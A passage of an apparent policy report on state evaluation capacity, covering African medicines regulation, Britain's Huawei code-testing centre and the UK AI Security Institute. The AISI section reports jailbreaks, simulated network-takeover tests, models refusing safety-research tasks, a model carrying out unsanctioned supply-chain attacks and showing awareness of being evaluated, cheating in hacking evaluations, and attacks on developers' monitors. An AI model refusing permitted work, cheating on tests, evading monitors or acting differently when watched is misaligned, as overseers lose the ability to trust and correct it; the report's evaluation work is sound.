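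WHO helps the agencies it grades to improve, which gives it a reason to grade them generously. In Mozambique, it assessed the regulator and helped fix the gaps it found. As a partial remedy, a new group of independent experts now advises WHO on whether its findings support the level it proposes, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, which reprints WHO's announcement.

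WHO's scale measures how reliably an agency does its whole job, whereas the four-level AI evaluation scale measures the most demanding testing a state can do. Kenya has two laboratories that meet WHO's standards for testing medicines and Uganda has one, although neither country has reached WHO's level 3. Those laboratories would be at level 2 on the AI scale because they can repeat known tests.

### How Zimbabwe reached level 3

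In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started reviewing applications together. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) lists the problems the regulators shared: huge backlogs, high staff turnover, too little money and limited ability to assess complex products such as biological medicines.

Zimbabwe's regulator supplied the coordinators for the reviews, the factory inspections and the wider regional project. From 2020 to 2023 it also worked with Eswatini, Namibia and South Africa on a project to improve the monitoring of side effects, as *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* describes. It had reached level 3 by July 2025, less than 12 years after the first joint session.

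Zambia, Botswana and Namibia started at the same time and had not reached level 3 by August 2026. Zimbabwe's staff may have learned more from running the scheme than the others did from taking part. But Zimbabwe may already have been the strongest of the four, which would explain why it got the organising work.

The cost of such a rise is unclear. WHO credits Mozambique's to years of "sustained investment" but gives no figure. A coalition of donors and agencies that works with WHO has invested over $125 million in strengthening regulators in 38 countries, or about $3.3 million each on average. WHO also reports that at least 673 staff from 39 African countries received support to build their skills between 2018 and 2024, which is only two or three people per country per year.

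### Full review, abridged review and recognition

In a full review, an agency examines all the maker's evidence on how a medicine is made, whether it works and whether it is safe. In an abridged review, the agency starts from a trusted regulator's assessment and examines only selected parts of the evidence, such as whether the results apply to local patients. Under recognition, the agency accepts the other regulator's decision once it has confirmed that the product is the same. Abridged review and recognition are both forms of reliance. FANR's treatment of the Korean reactor report was an abridged review.

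An agency remains responsible for its decision whichever method it uses, as *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* points out. If Zambia's regulator relies on a European regulator's report that overlooks a danger, Zambia's regulator still has to answer for approving the medicine there.

Even recognition takes some work, because the agency has to confirm that the product submitted to it is the one the other regulator approved. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) cites a finding that the American and Canadian regulators did not publish some of the details needed for this, such as a generic medicine's exact composition and the factory's address.

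### Twelve working days in Zambia

The American company Gilead makes lenacapavir, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The European Medicines Agency assessed it in 2025 under a procedure for medicines meant for use outside the European Union. Zambia then approved it in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18.

They used a WHO procedure described in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025). The company sends the national regulator the same application that the reference regulator saw. WHO obtains the reference regulator's unredacted assessment and inspection reports and shares them through a secure website. It also supplies a quality summary that the reference regulator has checked, so that the national regulator can confirm it has the same product. The national regulator then has 90 working days to decide.

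Under this procedure, Zambia could rely on others' scientific assessment, factory inspections and laboratory tests. It still had to make the decision, then monitor side effects among its patients and look for fake or substandard versions in its shops and clinics. A European regulator cannot do this monitoring for it. In surveys that WHO ran in the African Region in 2019 and 2020, 190 of 437 fully tested samples of antibiotics and malaria medicines had quality problems. Those samples may not be typical of all medicines on sale, but the problem is clearly large.

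Reliance does not guarantee that an agency will spend the time it saves on this local work. In the same region, 46 of the 47 states can assess the quality of a medical product, but only 25 regularly check all types of product on the market.

The 12 days also make the route look faster than it is. South Africa received its application in March 2025, while the European assessment was still under way, and followed its own national timetable. It approved lenacapavir at the end of October, just before Zambia. Zambia saved its staff a great deal of work, but its patients did not get the medicine any sooner than South Africa's. Approvals this fast are also unusual. The median registration through this route took 111 working days in 2025, including the time companies spent answering questions.

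### Reviewing together in southern Africa

The scheme the four regulators founded in 2013 is called ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. All 16 members of the Southern African Development Community now take part in some form.

A company that wants a joint review sends the same application and pays a fee to every country where it hopes to sell the medicine. At least two of these countries must be active members, meaning their staff can already review applications or inspect factories. A coordinator asks one country to write the first review and another to do a second. WHO checks the quality of both reports, and reviewers from the active members discuss them at a quarterly meeting. After the company has answered their questions, usually over two rounds, the group makes a recommendation. Each country then makes its own decision, because ZaZiBoNa has no legal power to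 approve medicines.

Sharing reviews saves a lot of work while still giving every country some to do. Suppose nine countries each receive the same 36 applications. Working alone, they would carry out 324 reviews in total. If two countries reviewed each application, they would carry out 72, or eight per country. If they all recognised a foreign decision instead, they would carry out none and get no practice.

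Sithole and colleagues report that by October 2019 the group had considered 289 products and finished with 203. It recommended 56% of those and rejected 20%, and companies withdrew the rest. The reviewers were evidently willing to reject products, although nobody has checked how often they were right.

The group aims to reach a recommendation within nine months. The median time was five months in 2014, nine in each of the next three years, 18 in 2018 and nine in the first ten months of 2019. Reviews were delayed partly because some countries sent the group's questions to companies late or not at all. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* reports that the group had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with an overall median of 12 months.

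Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo compare those 12 months with the 650 days that some national procedures take. The comparison makes ZaZiBoNa look faster than it is, because the 12 months leave out the time a country spends on an application before the joint review and the time it takes to decide afterwards. Two of the four people who judged the scheme a success in the 2020 evaluation also worked for the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates it.

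The reviewers learned mostly by doing the work. One participant quoted in *Best practices in the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* recalled that they "just jumped in and started doing the work" with WHO's guidelines, and had their own regional guidelines within a year. The group also held 16 training sessions in its first six years. Factory inspectors normally travel in threes, each from a different country, with one leading, one assisting and one observing. The observer learns by watching, as the Glasgow physicists did from Checkhov.

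There is less evidence that weaker agencies became strong ones this way. The group had nine active member countries in 2020. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* later found that all the other countries in the region had joined, but the number of active members was still nine. The group recommended about 114 products in its first six years and about 97 in the next six, although the pandemic may have slowed it down.

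### Staff who leave and donors who stop paying

High staff turnover was one of the reasons for founding ZaZiBoNa, and sharing reviews probably limits the harm it causes. If Namibia loses its only expert on a type of medicine, its remaining staff can still work with experts from eight other countries.

Training at the current rate would not make up for heavy turnover. If an agency gains 2.5 trained people a year, roughly the average that WHO's African figures imply, and 30% leave every year, it will never have more than about eight of them (2.5 / 0.30). If only 15% leave, it could reach about 17. Both turnover rates come from the earlier staffing example, because WHO does not report how many of the people it trains stay in their jobs.

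Funding is also unreliable. ZaZiBoNa's founders wanted it to survive without donors, so the host country pays for each meeting and manufacturers pay for inspections. But it has also depended on the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and the British government, among others. WHO reports that joint assessments across the African Region take place irregularly because donors fund them.

Aid cuts can also weaken the WHO department that trains and grades regulators. It lost 35 experienced staff in 2025, which its director called "a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity".

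How much skill people keep after a training programme ends is still unclear. WHO taught 1,978 people in 2025, not counting online courses, and recorded who they were and whether they were satisfied. It planned to measure systematically whether the training worked, but had not yet done so. WHO spends more than 40% of its training money on learning at work, such as joint inspections, and the Chinese and Italian evidence suggests that skills learned this way should last longer than those learned in a workshop.

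### Does an agency that borrows stop learning?

The case for reliance is that skilled reviewers are scarce. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, a study of South Africa's regulator, argues that agencies should avoid repeating each other's work and focus on tasks specific to their country, such as checking local factories and monitoring side effects. A country with ten reviewers gains very little by having them repeat a sound European assessment of lenacapavir.

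An agency that always relies on other regulators' assessments may never learn to tell a sound assessment from a poor one, or may lose that ability. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that 13 of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean recognised foreign approvals or shortened their own reviews because of them. It warns that without strong national teams, such reliance can lead to "indiscriminate approval of products with unknown benefit".

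ZaZiBoNa's record gives the objection some support. Its members do not jointly review medicines that WHO has already approved for international purchase, because most of them can rely on WHO's assessment. Of the first 289 products they considered, 274 were generics (copies of existing medicines) and only four were new. WHO still lists a limited ability to regulate innovative products among the African Region's problems. The regulators are weakest at the kind of review they have practised least, but the causation could also run the other way, since an agency has good reason to rely on others for the reviews it finds hardest.

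As a sensible compromise, an agency could review a small share of products in full even when it could rely on a foreign regulator's review, and read the foreign report only afterwards. By comparing the two, its staff would learn what they had missed, or occasionally what the foreign regulator had missed. An AI institute could do the same with open-weight models by running, say, one in ten of another institute's tests before looking at the published scores.

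AI evaluators probably need this practice more than medicines regulators do. A reviewer can compare a generic medicine with the original, whose effects doctors already know. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so a team that has only repeated old tests may be as unprepared for it as a regulator that has only reviewed generics would be for a new drug.

### No application, no sale

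A medicine's maker has to submit trial data before it can legally sell the product, so even a weak regulator can refuse to decide until the data arrive. Most states have no such right over AI models, and a developer can sell to their citizens over the internet without submitting anything.

Small medicines regulators therefore have more access than their skills alone would get them. ZaZiBoNa's inspectors can enter a factory and check private records against a standard, which in AI would be level 4 work. Zambia needed only level 1 skill for lenacapavir, but it had the full application and the complete European reports.

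The lack of a right to evidence also limits how much importing states can copy the sharing arrangements. WHO can pass on a thorough European report because the law forced the company to give European regulators the evidence. If no government can demand equivalent evidence from an AI developer, there may be no such report to share.

Joint review also benefits a medicine's maker, which can gain access to several markets by answering one set of questions. A regional AI institute, like those some have proposed for Africa, could offer developers a similar benefit. But a developer that can already sell in all those countries without a review has little reason to accept.

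## Britain's centre for testing Huawei equipment

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, was already selling in Britain when the government asked to inspect its products. Huawei agreed and paid for the inspections. For the next ten years, British specialists read Huawei's code and found serious faults. Huawei fixed many of them but did not change the working habits that caused them.

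BT, which runs much of the country's telephone and broadband network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that BT had told officials of Huawei's interest in the contract in 2003, but officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006. They knew the government could intervene, but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

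The main fear was that China might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt British communications. As other operators also bought from Huawei, the government proposed a testing centre. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate because it wanted to show other governments that they could trust it.

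### Huawei's staff, with the state's clearance

Huawei owned the centre, funded it and employed everyone in it. The first director had worked for 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and controlled the centre's hiring and budget. The staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must have. Vetting usually took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they were cleared.

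The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the UK National Security Adviser, rejected that recommendation because Huawei's own employees could use its code and talk to its engineers, whereas Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would hinder outsiders. The review recommended instead that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new Oversight Board check the centre's independence.

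The Board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone and Huawei. If they disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young examined whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or choice of products. GCHQ, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), judged the quality of the technical work.

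Ernst & Young reported no major problems in its audits from 2014 to 2020. In 2019 it found that Huawei had delivered eight of 57 requested items late, and that three reports on minor flaws had reached Huawei before the government or the operators. A weakness of this system was that GCHQ judged the competence of a centre it had helped to design. The centre kept producing findings that embarrassed Huawei, its owner, and Huawei's executives on the Board agreed to publish them, which is better evidence of the centre's independence.

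### What the testers looked for

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) describes two kinds of test. In a product evaluation, staff examined one type of equipment on its own. In a solution evaluation, they examined several products as an operator had connected them, because a flaw that is harmless in one network may be dangerous in another. The NCSC later set a target of evaluating every relevant product at least once every two years, and the centre met it.

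The staff reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, the staff could withhold the details from Huawei until the operators had protected themselves, and did so in 2019.

Many of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords, weak encryption and code that let an oversized message overwrite a device's memory. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations to see whether the company was improving. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the newer one contained six. That was progress, but the newer version still seemed to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

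Huawei required its programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 600 of some 5,600 direct calls to one family of these functions (11%) used unsafe versions. Elsewhere in the code, somebody had redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. An inspector who searched only for the unsafe function's name could have missed this.

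The NCSC also checked Huawei's practices in Shanghai in June 2018, where Huawei's engineers presented their process for managing outside software. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL and had them search the live development database for it. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use far too many versions of it, including some with known flaws. Together with the code inspections, this amounts to level 4 on the scale used for AI evaluation, because British staff used a developer's private files to check its claims.

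### From full to limited assurance

The Board published a report each year on the previous year's work.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance |
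| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in quality |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report again found that the risks were sufficiently mitigated in 2016. Product evaluations fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, since staff could do their core work only inside the secure building.

The centre had 22 staff in January 2013, about 30 in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019. The number of product evaluations grew much faster, which the NCSC attributed partly to software the centre had written to scan Huawei's code.

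Recruitment was hard throughout. From April to December 2015, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, the centre received 359 applications, held 115 telephone interviews and 29 in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. Three recruits failed vetting after joining in 2017, and one more did in 2018. Six people resigned in 2019, roughly 16% of the staff, which is close to the lower rate in the earlier staffing example. Only two left in 2020, but the centre depended on "a few very talented people" for its research.

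The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better testing and a few badly written components, and did not think the products had got worse. An importing state that counts the faults its AI evaluators find will have the same difficulty interpreting a rise, which may come from a worse model or a better team.

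The Board's conclusion also changed more because of what it knew than because the products had got worse. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* gives two main reasons for offering only limited assurance. Many products relied on another company's old operating system, which would lose regular support in 2020, although Huawei expected the products to last longer. The centre also could not show that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks.

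### Was the tested code the installed code?

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. Software tools then turn it into a binary, a long string of ones and zeros that the equipment runs but people can read only with great difficulty. Huawei sent source code to Banbury for inspection and binaries to the operators. The centre could therefore have found no faults in the source code while the operators installed binaries that did not match it.

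To rule this out, the centre tried to build each product itself:

1. Huawei supplies the complete source code, along with the tools and settings it used.
2. The centre uses them to build its own binary.
3. It compares this binary with the one that Huawei officially released.
4. If the two match, apart from differences that the staff can explain, the inspected code is the code in the release.
5. The centre or the operator confirms that the network is running that release and not another.

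A mismatch at the fourth step does not show whether somebody hid something in the released binary or the tools simply worked differently on the two occasions.

When the centre first attempted this in 2011, it failed at the first step. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been selecting only the code for features that British operators had bought, so the centre lacked some of the code that went into the product. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and seems to have supplied it since 2017. The National Security Adviser's 2013 review had called Huawei's cooperation "exemplary", and the Board gave full assurance for three years while the code was still incomplete. A review of procedures can easily miss such a gap, but trying to build the product exposes it because the build fails.

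The centre had the full code but had trouble with the second step, because Huawei itself could not reliably build the same product twice. Some of its tools produced different results from the same source code. Its build computers still held files from earlier jobs, and components with the same version number had different contents. By early 2018, after much joint work, Huawei could build one broadband product repeatably. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software their networks did not have.

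The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* records that the centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. Huawei promised to make matching possible for all official releases sold to British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that the progress would last, because Huawei was doing the matching as a special project for Britain rather than as a routine part of building its software.

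A match also applies to only one version. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The problem is worse for a hosted AI model, because the developer can change it after a foreign institute has tested it, and the institute cannot rebuild it.

Even a perfect match would show only that the centre had inspected the right code. The code could still be full of mistakes.

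### What Huawei fixed

Huawei was fairly good at fixing specific faults once the centre reported them. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network. Huawei fixed them on time, but also added a command that switched off other protections. It later rewrote part of the code, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* confirms that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020.

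Replacing the old operating system took longer. The NCSC identified the problem in 2017, and Huawei took 18 months to start work in the networks. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving 25%. The Board called this considerable progress, but the end of support does not make a circuit board safer, so unless the operators had removed the unsupported ones, the work had solved only 52% of the problem.

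Huawei did not fix the way it wrote and managed its software. British officials first demanded in 2010 that it keep proper track of its code and tools. The centre described many of the remaining problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings. Two years later, the NCSC concluded that the same problems existed across the company's products.

In 2018 the Board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei missed the first deadline, then submitted a plan that mostly described its existing procedures. After another four weeks it had made no real progress. It also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering, which the Board described as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". By the end of 2020 the Board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

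### Why the findings did not force repairs

The centre could report faults, but neither it nor the Board could stop an operator from buying or using a product. Operators received the findings and decided how much risk to accept. One operator installed a text-messaging system despite the problems the centre had found, expecting to upgrade to a version that the centre could evaluate. It had not upgraded by the time of the 2018 report. In 2013, only three of the five operators that used Huawei equipment were using the centre.

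The government had more power than the centre. A 1984 law allowed ministers to intervene in operators' contracts, but they would probably have faced a court challenge and had to compensate the operators. The NCSC could also direct Huawei to make particular repairs in an emergency, and did so once in 2019, but it could not order the company, which had well over 100,000 employees, to improve how it wrote software. The government did not introduce a bill to set security requirements for operators and give itself clearer powers over risky suppliers until 2020.

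### The American sanctions

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. The US later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre, so the centre had trouble getting some of its testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. Capacity Media, in *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*, described this as a way around the embargo. The Board said it was the only way to keep the centre running.

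The sanctions did more damage by making the centre's knowledge less useful. Huawei started to replace American components with parts from elsewhere, so its products were no longer the ones the centre had studied. Early analysis suggested that staff would have to spend much more time on hardware and might therefore have to assess fewer products. The sanctions also probably made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system.

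In January 2020 the government decided that operators could keep using Huawei equipment within limits, as long as the centre continued its work. In May the United States tightened its rules on products that foreign companies make with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it might no longer be able to give sufficient assurance for some Huawei products. In July the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, as IT World Canada reported, and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

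The Board had offered only limited assurance since 2018, yet in January 2020 the government still allowed Huawei to stay. That suggests the sanctions mattered more to the ban than the centre's findings did. The sanctions may not have been the only reason, since American officials had been warning other countries about Huawei for some time.

### Deep knowledge, little leverage

One reading of this history is that an importing state can come to know a foreign product very well. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called the Board's report that year the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any government to date. The centre's staff worked out why Huawei could not reproduce its own software, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei fully understood what went into each build. This knowledge was useful even without repairs, because operators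 could keep the weakest equipment away from public connections and watch it more closely.

It also let Britain judge the supplier's claims. Huawei (2019) said that year's report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the faults were the result of Chinese state interference. At the time, the centre could not show that it had inspected the installed code, so it could not prove that there were no backdoors.

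Britain's expertise built on earlier work, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. GCHQ had decades of experience in related work and supplied the centre's first director. Getting Huawei's code seems to have held the centre back more than learning to read it did. Huawei did not begin to release both main parts of it until March 2012, seven years after BT signed its contract.

The case also suggests, less encouragingly, that understanding a product gives a buyer little leverage once it is installed. Huawei repaired specific faults, probably because it cared about its reputation and its British customers, but eight years of testing did not get it to manage its code properly. The operators could not easily threaten to switch suppliers, since replacing equipment across the country would take years.

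Both readings seem right. Britain learned more about Huawei than the UAE's nuclear regulator learned about Korean reactors in its first review, but the UAE could refuse to let a reactor start. An importing state would be in a stronger position if, before signing the contract, it secured full access and the right to stop paying when the supplier does not make repairs.

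## Britain's AI Security Institute: a state evaluator built in three years

Britain was still removing Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks when it began to build an evaluator for AI. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI, had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the advert for its next head. By comparison, the Huawei centre had 39 people at the end of 2019.

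Most of AISI's technical staff must therefore be fairly new. If there were about 30 in May 2024 and about 100 two years later, at least 70 of the 100 had joined in those two years.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. That is about £330,000 per member of staff, though it has to cover more than salaries. AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion.

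The institute was already producing results in April 2024, when it tested publicly available models for hacking ability, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of their safeguards and the ability to act on their own. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's training to refuse, worked on them. By then it had also tested one frontier model before its release.

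### Hiring outside the normal rules

British law normally requires departments to fill civil-service jobs through fair and open competition. The people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring and describes what followed in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

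The law lets the Commission exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission gave AISI "class approvals", which let AISI fill several posts of an agreed type without seeking approval for each person. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it had appointed. The Commission approved a few posts at first, allowed more once the reporting worked, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

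The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI hired under such approvals, with dates from April to October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director who runs a large part of a department. The 15 included the heads of testing and alignment, but also several software and research engineers, so AISI could apparently pay specialists at the level of senior managers. It still pays less than the private sector, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Director AISI* offered between £100,000 and £162,500 for the Director's job.

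Several of AISI's early leaders came from the companies it would be testing. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, both research directors in 2024, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, a later interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. The leaders from AI companies knew how developers build and test models, and the people from GCHQ knew how attackers work, two of the hardest parts of evaluation to learn from a manual.

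These people's contribution is difficult to separate from that of money and computing. One clue is that in May 2024 AISI said the software agents it had built were among the top three on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants. Building a good agent is a large part of elicitation, so AISI had some of that skill within a year.

This challenges Cohen and Levinthal, who doubted that an organisation could quickly buy the ability to learn. AISI bought much of that ability, as the UAE's nuclear regulator did, perhaps because both were new bodies. But Britain started with more than DSIT's lone researcher. The department had almost no expertise in AI, but the country had GCHQ, strong universities and Google DeepMind.

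### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking ability before release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises at four difficulty levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". On the two hardest levels, AISI gave each model up to 50 million tokens and averaged the results of five attempts. No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

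These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed them all, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

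Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60% by the Wilson formula. But AISI mainly needed to know whether the model could take over such a network at all, and one success would have been enough to show that it could.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The evidence supports little more than AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had got it into the network. AISI said it could not be sure about well-defended systems.

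AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. AISI had correctly warned in April that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower proved little. The rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because the Wilson interval for six out of ten runs from 31% to 83%. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

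### When the tests become too easy

AISI also tracks models' time horizons. To keep results comparable, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows this understates what they can do. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours.

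At that point the tests could no longer measure the best models. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It had very few timings for the longest tasks. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, though METR found a similar one, about 4.2 months, on software tasks.

A state evaluator's tests therefore become outdated quickly. If the best model has a horizon of two hours and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach 12 hours in about a year. By then, a team that had stopped writing new tests would be repeating old ones that every leading model passes. AISI is now building test networks with active defenders.

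Harder tests also cost more to run. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Ten attempts on a single simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, can use up to a billion tokens.

### What Anthropic changed

Neither of AISI's two accounts of the Mythos tests mentions a change that Anthropic made because of them. Anthropic did start a programme worth over $100 million to help secure critical software, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this when it announced the model, because it considered the model so dangerous. The programme was therefore probably not a response to AISI's published results. A month later, AISI found that the model had become better at hacking.

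AISI says more generally that it has driven "concrete safety improvements" at leading developers, and it describes voluntary security work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The claim is plausible because a developer has good reason to fix a weakness that a friendly tester finds before release. But outsiders cannot tell which repairs the developers would have made anyway. The Huawei centre's Oversight Board published an annual account of the faults that remained, and AISI could publish a similar account of faults once repairs made them safe to describe.

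### Looking for sabotage

AISI tests what a model will do, as well as what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage.

However, that version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. Refusal is less worrying than sabotage because it is visible, but it also weakens the reassuring result, since evaluators can't tell whether a model would have sabotaged a task it declined to do.

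AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had launched it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the newsletter Transformer. A government with only OpenAI's description would have had a much more favourable view of the model. Transformer also reports that the model was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so its behaviour in simulations may not match its behaviour in use.

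In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### Level 4, with the developers' consent

AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of March 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). Testing unreleased models puts AISI at level 4. It has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use on their own models. This work is closer to an audit because it examines the companies' practices.

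AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for all this because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make them share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked developers not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI's access resumed only after 17 days.

Without that access, AISI would still be at level 3, and its tests would not be badly out of date. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but over a broader set of abilities. Because Britain has run its own tests, it can compare the two figures and understand why they differ.

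AISI cannot block a release either, so its influence depends on ministers listening, which they seem to do. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read passages from the letter aloud at a parliamentary hearing the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations". In Zahra and George's terms, AISI has potential capacity and direct access to the person who could turn it into realised capacity, though a speech is still far from a decision to refuse or restrict a model.

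### Who leaves, and how often

AISI publishes how many people it employs, but not how many leave, how long they stay or where they go next. Its growth is consistent with either low or high turnover. Going from 30 to 100 technical staff in two years would have taken about 90 hires if 15% left each year, and about 110 if 30% did. Either is possible with AISI's budget. The difference will matter more when AISI stops growing and has to replace 15 or 30 people a year to stay the same size.

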